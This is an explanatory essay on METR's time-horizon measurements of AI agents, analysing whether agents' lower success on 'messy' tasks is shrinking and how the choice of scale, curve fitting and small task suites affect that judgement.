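# Are AI agents catching up on messy tasks? Whether the penalty is shrinking or persistent

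## What makes a task messy, and how is the penalty measured?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. The model issues a command, receives the result, and repeats this until it submits an answer. Agents are far more reliable at some kinds of work than at others, and task length explains only part of the difference. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what agents can do, found that they also do worse on "messy" tasks, meaning tasks with a loosely stated goal, no easy way to check the answer, or serious consequences for mistakes. Most paid work is messy to some degree, so forecasts of automation depend on whether this penalty is shrinking as models improve.

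Two programming tasks might each take a skilled person about an hour. In the first, the agent writes a script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that is the source of most of the terms used here, puts this task at 56 minutes. In the second, the agent has to identify a hidden mathematical function by entering numbers and observing the output, and each number it tries counts against it. METR's tests include tasks of this kind, and the version imagined here also takes a person 56 minutes.

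The script is easy to check. The agent can run it on the examples, compare the output with the correct files, fix what differs and run it again, so a poor first attempt does little harm. With the hidden function, a formula that fits the ten points the agent has already paid for may fail on the eleventh, and the agent has to pay again to find out. Kwa and colleagues report that the hidden-function tasks were among the hardest for agents in their length range, and that agents often could not tell whether a solution was right when they had no tests or answer-checking script to run. In half of the 32 failed runs they examined by o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024, the agent gave up early or submitted work it had not checked, though this may partly be because o1's failures came on harder tasks.

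People find the second task awkward too, but their 56 minutes already include the extra time this takes. The messiness penalty is the agent's additional difficulty, measured by how much less often it succeeds on a messy task than on a clean task that takes a person equally long. Measuring it first requires knowing how well an agent should do on a task of a given length.

### From human minutes to a time horizon

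METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. The success rate is 50% unless a source gives another.

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same kind of tasks as the agents, and paid bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times, an average on a logarithmic scale that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, made up of 97 from HCAST, a METR collection of software and reasoning problems, seven eight-hour research-engineering problems, and 66 tiny decisions, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. *Think Fast* (2026), a later paper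 that reuses the public part of HCAST, lists building a basic web server and finding facts in a folder of research papers among its tasks. Kwa and colleagues estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks because they had no usable human timings for them.

Next, the agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each. A program scores every attempt, and METR converts the score into a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a scale, the cut-off is based on human performance.

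The third step fits a curve to the results for each agent:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the input to σ by the same amount as going from 5 hours to 10.

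On the same curve, σ(*x*) reaches 0.8 when *x* is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by e^(1.39/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a *β* of roughly 0.8 to 1. They estimated o1's 50% horizon at about 39 minutes. If its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, o1 completes 8-minute tasks 80% of the time, and the curve predicts about a 42% chance of success on a 56-minute task.

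METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar human length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Messiness is one possible explanation for this variation.

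The human times are also less reliable than the formula makes them look. The people METR timed came to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Counting only successful attempts also biases the times, since often more than half of the people failed on long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

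An agent's measured horizon also depends on which tasks are used and which people are timed on them. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). This dependence affects the newest agents most. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

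### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to affect how agents perform and to be more common in hard real-world work than in their tests. Two contractors and a researcher labelled which features were present in each task from HCAST and RE-Bench (a set of eight-hour research problems). A task's messiness score is the number of features present, from 0 to 16.

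A task has a *real-life source* if it represents a whole piece of real work or comes from a real problem, and nobody has deliberately cut it down. Fixing a bug from a company's backlog would count, but fixing one planted in a ten-line practice script would not.

A task is *resource limited* when success depends on using a limited resource that the agent cannot easily replenish. Managing that resource must matter more than managing the usual limits on time and computing cost, which do not count on their own. The hidden-function task fits well if the agent has only a fixed number of probes.

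A task is *not easily resettable* when an agent that hasn't planned ahead cannot readily return to the starting state. One example is reorganising a customer database in place, with no backup and no log of changes. The definition leaves out obvious blunders such as deleting the whole working environment.

The next feature, *irreversible mistake availability*, applies if someone at the 20th percentile of skill among people with a background in the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of their work. In chess, one careless move can do this.

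More than one feature covers unclear feedback. *No provided verification mechanisms* applies when the task gives the agent no way to check its answer midway and checking takes real work, as with the hidden function. *Difficult counterfactuals* applies when the agent cannot easily tell whether its own action caused an effect. In Kwa and colleagues' example, an agent tunes a network of computers that sometimes slows down for unrelated reasons, so a slowdown after a change might be due to the change, a busy hour or chance.

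The other ten features also make a task messier. The environment may change, opponents may exploit weak play, and the agent may have to coordinate in real time. Scoring may not be purely automatic, its rules may leave the agent unsure what to aim for, and a useful result may have to meet unstated requirements. The agent may also need to seek out information, modify its own tools or code, or make lasting improvements to itself. Finally, an unusual twist may account for much of the difficulty.

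The score is simple but crude because every feature counts for one point, whether it makes the task slightly harder or nearly impossible. By these definitions, the hidden-function task would score at least three points because it limits probes, lacks a check and requires seeking information.

METR's tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, so the messier half of the scale is empty. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that tasks this artificial reveal almost nothing about whether agents will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong as a verdict on the messiness score, since the tasks vary on many of the features and the score picks up that variation. But the objection holds for features on which the tasks hardly vary. A program scores every task, for example, so the messiness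 score provides little evidence about work that only a person can judge. Lee's list of workplace difficulties includes goals that change along the way and colleagues who disagree about whether the result is any good, and the suite contains little of either.

### From the score to a penalty

Kwa and colleagues compute an "excess success rate", which is the observed success rate on a task minus the rate that the fitted curve predicts from the task's length.

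The curve predicts that o1 will succeed 42% of the time on each of the two 56-minute tasks. If, to use invented results, o1 passed the file-conversion task in 50% of its runs and the hidden-function task in 26%, the excess would be +8 percentage points on the first and −16 on the second. The messiness penalty would be the 24-point gap between them. The −16 alone would understate the penalty because METR fits the curve to all its tasks, including messy ones, so an excess of zero describes a typical task in the suite rather than a clean one.

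Across the real HCAST tasks, each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, relative to what task length alone would predict. Kwa and colleagues present this linear estimate only as a rough guide. Messiness scores explained about a quarter of the variation in how far success rates departed from the length-based prediction (R² = 0.251), so other factors explain much of why some tasks are harder for agents than others of the same length.

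An appendix to the same paper also uses a relative version of excess success, which divides the difference by the predicted rate. If the curve predicts 8% and the agent succeeds 4% of the time, the shortfall is only four percentage points in absolute terms but 50% in relative terms.

There are reasons to be careful with the penalty. Messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer, and very few short tasks score high on messiness, so the correction for length relies on few direct comparisons. Kwa and colleagues also chose the features partly because current models seemed to struggle with them. This probably makes the penalty look larger than a neutral list would, and they expect the score to predict less well for models released long before or after the analysis. Over several years, the penalty could therefore appear to shrink merely because newer models have different weaknesses.

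Making a task messier can sometimes make it easier for an AI agent. In one small experiment, METR took an HCAST task that involves finding a fact in a folder of research papers, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. Most readers would call the result messier, and the time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the "AR report", missed the file because its title was slightly different, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly and found the report more often. This is one agent on one task, but it is a good reason to treat the messiness score as an average tendency, not a prediction about any single task.

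### Same rate or separate bottleneck

Researchers disagree about what happens to the penalty as agents improve. The same-rate reading is that the time horizon on messy tasks is shorter but doubles as quickly as the horizon on clean ones, so messy work follows after a fixed number of doublings. Kwa and colleagues' comparison of messier and cleaner tasks points to this reading. The separate-bottleneck reading is that messy work depends on abilities that improve more slowly, so the gap between the two horizons grows. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He says that tests a machine can mark favour cut-and-dried tasks, and that agents have progressed much more slowly on real work inside AI companies than the benchmarks suggest. One possible cause of a widening gap is the way models are trained. Developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics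 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, but the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. The same-rate reading requires those gains to carry over to messy work about as fast as they arrive on clean work, and the newer evaluations by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) leave open whether they do.

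## What would count as the penalty shrinking?

Whether the messiness penalty is shrinking depends partly on the unit used to measure it, so people can correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same results. The gap in success rates between clean and messy tasks can widen in percentage points while the ratio between their time horizons stays fixed and the wait for agents to manage messy work gets shorter.

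Three measures of the penalty matter besides the gap in percentage points. The gap in log-odds is the difference between clean and messy tasks in the logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which has no floor or ceiling. The horizon factor is how many times shorter the time horizon is on messy tasks than on clean ones. The calendar delay is how long agents take to reach a given success rate on messy tasks after reaching it on clean ones.

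### A penalty that never changes

Suppose an agent's chance of success follows this curve, with numbers chosen for illustration:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(0.6 \times \log_2(h/t)\big)$$

This is Kwa and colleagues' curve, with the logarithm in base 2 and *h* as the agent's horizon on clean tasks. The term log₂(*h*/*t*) is the number of doublings from the task length *t* to that horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the range they found.

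If messiness permanently divides every agent's horizon by 8, or 2³, an agent does as well on a messy task as an agent whose horizon is three doublings shorter does on a clean task of the same length.

| Clean horizon compared with task length | Clean success | Messy success | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Horizon factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings below | 8.3% | 1.5% | 6.8 | 1.8 | 8 |
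| Equal | 50.0% | 14.2% | 35.8 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 2 doublings above | 76.9% | 35.4% | 41.4 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 6 doublings above | 97.3% | 85.8% | 11.5 | 1.8 | 8 |

For a one-hour task, the rows correspond to clean horizons of about 4 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 64 hours, with gaps of 7, 36, 41 and 12 points. An evaluator would conclude that performance on messy tasks was falling behind if they tested only the agents in the top two rows, but catching up fast if they tested only those in the bottom two.

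The gap changes size because the curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Messy tasks reach the steep part three doublings after clean tasks do. The gap peaks at 42 points, when the agent passes 71% of clean tasks and 29% of messy ones.

Equal gains in percentage points don't show whether the penalty is shrinking either. If the clean horizon starts at the task's length and doubles three times, clean success rises from 50% to 86% and messy success from 14% to 50%. Both gain 36 points, and the horizon factor stays at 8. If clean success instead rises from 20% to 60% and messy success from 5% to 45%, both gain 40 points, but the odds of success grow sixfold on clean tasks and more than fifteenfold on messy ones. On the curve above, the horizon factor then falls from about 6 to 2. Starting levels therefore matter in judging Kwa and colleagues' finding that messier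 and cleaner tasks under an hour both gained 40 points.

The same thing happens with real figures for shorter and longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the odds of success grew about 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones.

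### When log-odds mislead

In the worked example, the log-odds gap is the slope times the number of doublings in the factor of 8, or 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The two scales agree on how the penalty has changed only if the slope stays the same. If newer agents had a slope of 0.9, the same factor would produce a gap of 2.7, and the penalty would seem to have grown by half on the log-odds scale.

METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each agent. METR (2026) tested alternatives in a March note on modelling assumptions, using about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. It fitted each version with one family left out, then predicted the results on that family. A single slope shared by all agents predicted best, which is some reason to treat log-odds and horizon factors as interchangeable when comparing agents. In this note, METR did not test whether messy and clean tasks have different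 slopes.

Log-odds are also unreliable near the ends of the scale. An agent with a 1.5% chance on a messy task will fail all eight of its runs 89% of the time, and a success rate of zero has no finite log-odds. Near the top, the problem is faulty tasks. If 5% of both clean and messy tasks were broken, so that no agent could pass them, clean success in the last row of the table would fall to 92% and messy success to 82%. The horizon factor calculated from those rates would be 3.3 instead of 8, so the penalty would appear to have shrunk by more than half because broken tasks had capped the scores. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) similarly warns that if flawed tasks cap a benchmark's scores at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

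The choice of scale also matters for error rates. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which a task consists of *n* independent steps, each with a chance ε of going wrong. An agent's horizon, the length of the longest task it completes half the time, is then about 0.69/ε steps. With an error rate of 1% per step on clean work and 8% on messy work, the horizons are 69 and 8 steps. If training halves both error rates, the gap between them falls from 7 percentage points to 3.5, but the ratio of the horizons barely changes. This is one way the penalty could be a constant factor, because messiness that multiplies the error rate by 8 divides the horizon by roughly 8 at every level of ability.

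A constant factor would not show that this happens, though. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, argues that a curve of success against length cannot separate how risk builds up during a task from differences between tasks. A 14% success rate on messy tasks could mean that the agent has a one-in-seven chance of passing each task, or that it always passes one task in seven and always fails the rest. GPT-5 always passed a third of its tasks and always failed another third, which suggests that the second pattern is common.

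### From a horizon factor to a delay

If *F* is the horizon factor, the messy horizon reaches a given length when the clean horizon is *F* times that length. The clean horizon needs log₂(*F*) doublings to get there from the length itself. With a doubling time *D*,

$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2(F)$$

If agents' time horizon is 8 times shorter on messy work than on clean work, it needs three doublings to reach the current clean level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of 7 months for the longer trend and possibly 4 months in 2024. The delay would be 21 months at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one, so it can shrink even if agents have made no special progress on messiness. Its length depends on the pace after agents have mastered the clean version of a task, since that is when they catch up on the messy version.

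Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the penalty, even a large constant factor causes a fairly short delay. METR said in its January note that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because models perceive images poorly. That gap is between kinds of work and doesn't measure messiness, but a permanent factor of that size would mean a delay of 37 to 47 months if horizons double every 7 months, or 21 to 27 months if they double every 4.

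A longer doubling time delays the projection far more than a shorter horizon does. In a projection by Kwa and colleagues, a model with a 39-minute horizon needs eight doublings, or 4.8 years, to reach a month of human work. Halving the horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years. The disagreement between the two readings matters so much because a constant factor resembles the halved horizon, while a separate bottleneck resembles the longer doubling time.

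The formula gives the delay until agents succeed as often on messy tasks as on clean ones, but they may take much longer to become as useful. According to METR's January note, some work is worth handing to an AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because reliability is critical and checking is hard. On the curve above, going from 80% to 98% takes another 4.2 doublings. If people would accept 80% on a clean task but need 98% on its messy counterpart, a factor of 8 implies a wait of about seven doublings, only three of which come from the messiness penalty. The exact figure is uncertain because METR's task suite is too small to fit a curve at such high success rates.

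### What each reading predicts

Under the same-rate reading, the horizon factor stays constant. Under the separate-bottleneck reading, it grows, and in the extreme case the messy horizon plateaus. The factor could also fall if agents improved faster on messy work than on clean work. The table shows what each possibility looks like when evaluators keep testing new agents on tasks of a fixed length, assuming the slope stays constant.

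| Horizon factor | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Calendar delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Can widen at first, then closes early | Narrows | Shortens at a steady doubling time |
| Constant | Widens, then closes | Stays the same | Stays the same, or shortens if doubling speeds up |
| Growing | Widens further, then closes late | Widens | Lengthens as tasks get longer, if both doubling times are steady |
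| Growing because the messy horizon has stopped | Widens and stays wide | Keeps widening | No end for tasks the agent cannot yet do |

The percentage-point gap is a poor guide even to whether the penalty is growing or shrinking. Suppose the horizon on clean tasks rises from one-sixteenth of the task length to the full task length, while the factor by which messiness shortens that horizon falls from 8 to 4. Agents are getting relatively better at messy work, but the gap grows from 7 points to 27.

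The opposite error, concluding that the penalty is shrinking when it is growing, is also possible and more dangerous for a forecaster. Suppose the clean horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 4 months, while the messy horizon starts 8 times shorter and doubles every 8 months. On one-hour tasks, clean success starts at 50% and messy success at 14%. After two years they are at 97% and 50%, and after four years at almost 100% and 86%. The gap grows from 36 points to 47 and then falls to 14, so a chart of one-hour tasks would seem to show the penalty going away. Over the same period, the clean horizon grows from 8 times the messy horizon to 64 times and then 512 times. The delay grows too, because messy success reaches 50% two years after clean success on one-hour tasks, but three years after it on eight-hour tasks.

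Only a plateau would keep the gap in points open permanently, so rising scores on a fixed set of messy tasks are good evidence against a plateau but weak evidence against a separate bottleneck. Naam argues from horizons, comparing the growth of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon with extrapolations of METR's chart. Horizons are the right scale for this dispute, provided the two series measure tasks in comparable ways.

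### Ten times as long, but how much harder?

The horizon factor also has a weakness, because it assumes that equal multiples of human time add equal difficulty for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models.

They estimated how hard each task was for AIs using item-response theory, a set of methods from exam scoring that infer a question's difficulty from who gets it right. They also fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to how long the task takes humans. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold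 increases.

The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of prediction for unseen task families, though much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two approaches give nearly the same results. The analysis also produced a direct estimate of each model's ability, which, once rescaled, almost exactly reproduced METR's trend. So the flat stretch has little effect on the general picture of progress, but it has more effect on what a ratio between two horizons means.

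Suppose, for example, that difficulty rises one step with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it stays flat, and that messiness always adds three steps. An agent with an eight-hour clean horizon then has a messy horizon of one hour, a factor of 8. For an agent with a one-hour clean horizon, the first step lowers the horizon to 30 minutes. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are equally difficult, so the other two steps lower the horizon from 2 minutes to 30 seconds, for a total factor of 120. As agents' clean horizon grew from one hour to eight, the factor would drop from 120 to 8 with no change in the difficulty that messiness adds.

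This is an exaggeration, because the real curve isn't completely flat. But the best models' horizons did cross that stretch as they rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 39 minutes with o1. A horizon factor from 2023 or 2024 could have grown and then shrunk for this reason alone.

The flat stretch may partly reflect how METR timed people. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That lengthens the task for a person without necessarily making it harder for a model. Whatever the cause, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the present suite, should follow a straight line. The delay formula is therefore uncertain for projects lasting weeks, since three doublings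 at that length might be easier or harder to achieve than three doublings today.

### Comparing groups of different length

Messier tasks tend to be longer. If a clean group had 15-minute tasks and a messy group had 2-hour tasks, the eightfold difference in length would produce exactly the success rates in the worked example on the illustrative curve, even with no messiness penalty. An evaluator who compared raw success rates would find a large penalty due entirely to length.

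Excess success rates correct for this, but the correction is only as accurate as the curve used to predict success. A straight line fitted through the flat stretch overestimates success on 2-minute tasks and underestimates it on 30-minute ones. If the messier tasks are towards the longer end of that stretch, their predicted success is too low, which makes the penalty look too small. Restricting the comparison to tasks under an hour helps, but that range still includes 2-minute and 50-minute tasks, which are more than four doublings apart in length.

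Errors in the human times add to the problem. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR also notes that most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Agents look better than they should on tasks whose recorded lengths are too long. Messy tasks are longer, so this effect is probably larger for them, which would again hide some of the penalty.

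METR's standard curve has no term for messiness. The March note lists adding one as a reasonable change that METR did not make, so anyone who wants a horizon factor has to split the tasks by messiness and fit a horizon to each group. METR says the choice of tasks alone often leaves a single horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. If the errors in two such horizons were independent, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, so a measured factor of 8 could be anything from 3 to 21. Splitting the suite increases the uncertainty further, because each group has fewer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of the model–task pairs, so repeating runs helps little.

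Changes in the factor are easier to measure than its size. An unusually hard set of messy tasks lowers every agent's score, so much of the error cancels when evaluators compare agents on the same tasks. ErnestScribbler found the same pattern in METR's overall trend. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even where the horizons shifted a great deal. However, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could bias the doubling time as well. This possibility is untested.

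Even so, a moderate bottleneck would be hard to detect. Kwa and colleagues' messiness comparison covers 28 months, from January 2023 to May 2025. If the clean horizon doubled every 7 months and the messy horizon every 14, the factor between them would have quadrupled. If the messy horizon doubled every 8 months instead, the factor would have grown by only about 40%, which would be easy to miss with a suite this small.

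## Did messier tasks improve as fast as cleaner ones in METR's data?

Between 2023 and 2025, success on the messier half of METR's tasks rose by about as many percentage points as success on the cleaner half, from a lower level. This comparison, from an appendix to the METR paper that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first released as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, is the main evidence for the view that messier and cleaner tasks improve at the same rate. It is good evidence that progress on messier tasks did not stop, but it could easily have missed a moderate slowdown.

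### The split

Kwa and colleagues divided the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half, then plotted each model's success rate in each half against its release date. They left out the 66 decisions that take people at most 30 seconds. They also gave similar tasks less weight, so nine crossword puzzles counted as three tasks.

On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half between January 2023 and May 2025. The comparison can't be extended to older models, because GPT-3 passed none of the HCAST tasks and a version of GPT-3.5 passed 1%. The first model with a useful score is the original GPT-4, from March 2023, so the January starting point presumably comes from a fitted line.

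Longer tasks have their own panels, but Kwa and colleagues don't quantify the change shown there. They conclude only that improvement on the messier tasks is "not obviously slower". The closest figures they report are the average success rates for HCAST, where most tasks are fairly short, and for RE-Bench, whose seven tasks each take eight hours.

| Model | Released | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
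| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | November 2023 | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 30% | 0% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 65% | 40% |

In the two years to February 2025, success rose by 35 points on HCAST but only 4 on RE-Bench, so agents could have appeared to plateau on long research tasks. Two months later, o3 scored 36 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on RE-Bench and only 7 points higher on HCAST. The two sets of tasks differ in length and subject as well as messiness, so the table isn't a test of the penalty. But it shows that when a model's success rate is near zero, the model can get much closer to succeeding without that rate changing.

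METR's original suite also has very few long tasks to compare. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 between one and four hours long. Even if they split evenly by messiness, each half would have only seven.

### What "no evidence" means here

Kwa and colleagues write that they found "no evidence of either much slower performance trends, or a plateau" specific to the messier tasks. This is a weaker claim than saying that performance improved at the same rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. They designed these checks to detect large differences in trend, and the results do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks an AI would need to do to replace a software engineer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's shorter post accompanying the paper, describes the trends on subsets of the tasks as similar but noisier.

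HCAST and RE-Bench contribute 104 tasks, or 52 per half. Agents usually pass a given task every time or fail it every time, so a 40-point rise means that about 40% of the tasks in a half went from fail to pass. If each half is a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks, a rough calculation gives a margin of about 19 points either way on the difference between the two gains, from sampling error alone. Even if both halves gained equally in the sample, the true gain on messier tasks could therefore be almost 20 points smaller or larger than the gain on cleaner ones.

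The real margin of error is wider, because the 40-point result uses only the tasks under an hour and because results on tasks in the same family tend to be similar. Testing more models would not narrow it much. Models mostly succeed on the same tasks (the correlation between their success rates is about 0.71), so an unrepresentative set of messy tasks skews the results for all of them in the same way.

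A separate problem is that the small number of models makes doubling times unstable. Using only HCAST and RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about six months from nine models from 2023 and 2024, plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Only two of those models date from 2023, but when they restricted the data to models from 2024, the estimate fell to about three months. Separate doubling times for the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks would be even less stable.

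The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days, about a fifth shorter, on the enlarged one. The messier and cleaner halves share no tasks, so a difference of that size between them could easily result from which tasks METR happened to have rather than from their messiness.

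One of the paper's main authors wrote in METR's January 2026 note that the data are "insufficient to do some secondary and subset analyses". That is a good reason to be cautious about any comparison between two halves of a suite this small, although the remark is not specifically about messiness.

### Messier tasks are also longer

Looking only at tasks under an hour does not fully correct for messier tasks being longer, because the messier tasks in that group are probably still closer to an hour long.

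Suppose that the cleaner tasks take 5 minutes, the messier ones take 40 minutes, and messiness has no effect. An agent's horizon grows from 4 minutes, about GPT-4's level, to 50 minutes, about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On the illustrative curve used earlier, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, success rises from 45% to 88% on the 5-minute tasks and from 12% to 55% on the 40-minute ones. Both groups gain 43 points, and the messier group stays well below the cleaner one. This pattern is very close to what METR found.

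The lengths in this example are invented, and the actual difference in length between the halves is probably smaller. But matching gains alone don't show that the messiness penalty held steady, because a difference in length can produce the same pattern. As discussed earlier, equal gains in percentage points are also compatible with a horizon factor that is rising, falling or constant.

The estimate of 8.1 points lost per messiness point is better evidence that a penalty exists, because it accounts for task length. But Kwa and colleagues report a single estimate for agents in general. To find out whether the penalty was shrinking, they would have to estimate it separately for GPT-4, o1 and o3.

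### From METR's tasks to a research paper

METR's tasks average 3.2 points for messiness, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each point continued to cost 8.1 percentage points, the loss compared with an average METR task would be

$$(9 - 3.2)\times 8.1 \approx 47 \quad\text{to}\quad (15 - 3.2)\times 8.1 \approx 96 \text{ points}$$

If an agent would succeed half the time on an average METR task of a given length, its predicted success rate on a research paper of the same length would be between −46% and 3%. Success rates can't be negative, so the line must flatten somewhere, but we can't tell where because METR has no tasks in that range.

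Using log-odds avoids the impossible numbers. Near a 50% success rate, 8.1 points is about 0.32 in log-odds, or a little over half a doubling on the illustrative curve. The research paper would then be about three to six doublings harder than an average METR task, for a horizon factor of roughly 9 to 80. This extrapolation goes just as far beyond the data as the straight-line one, but its forecast is very different. An agent that always succeeds on average METR tasks would still nearly always fail at the messiest research papers on the straight line, while on the log-odds version it would succeed at them after a few more doublings.

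Kwa and colleagues' finding about trends applies to the same limited range of tasks. None of the tasks involve other autonomous agents, and very few have serious consequences for a single mistake. The researchers list these differences from real work and say they cast doubt on whether the rapid gains will carry over to it.

The way METR builds its tasks may also make progress on the messier and cleaner halves look more alike than it would outside the suite. In its January note, METR says that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. If developers apply that rule to messy and clean tasks alike, models will tend to master both kinds at a similar pace. Messy work that models won't manage for ten years would be left out, so it couldn't slow the measured progress on the messier half. This is only a possible bias, and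 Kwa and colleagues say they designed most HCAST tasks to be realistic rather than as hard as possible, but it's still a reason to be cautious about applying the result to messy work in general.

### Features chosen with particular models in mind

Kwa and colleagues concede that they chose the messiness features partly for their effect on the models of the time. The measured penalty is therefore likely to shrink in later models, even if those models are no better at messy work in general. Suppose that 5 of the 8.1 points lost per feature come from lasting difficulties and the other 3.1 from weaknesses specific to the models of early 2025. A later generation with different weaknesses would lose only about 5 points per feature, so the penalty would seem to have fallen by almost 40%. But someone who made a new list of features by watching the new models fail might find a penalty of 8 points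 again.

Agents' weaknesses change between model generations. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that GPT-4 had repeated an action that wasn't working in over a third of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Giving up early or submitting unchecked work accounted for about a quarter of GPT-4's failures and half of o1's. A list based on GPT-4's failures might have emphasised tasks where an agent can get stuck in a loop, while one based on o1's would emphasise tasks where it has to check its own answer.

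Some of the difficulty will probably last, though. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between models in which tasks were harder or easier than expected from their length. Models from different companies therefore tend to struggle with the same tasks for reasons other than length. But these models all came from a period of about two years, and developers trained them in broadly similar ways, so the correlation is weaker evidence about models several years apart.

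In the original comparison, the selection problem may have made progress on the messier half of tasks look slower than it was. Features picked to match the weaknesses of models in early 2025 should hurt those models more than they hurt GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues still found no obvious slowdown on the messier half. In a comparison from 2025 to 2027, the bias would instead make the penalty appear to shrink.

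### Witkin's objection

Witkin argues that METR publicised the wrong graph. He thinks the main result should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, because METR treats messiness as part of what separates its tasks from hard real work.

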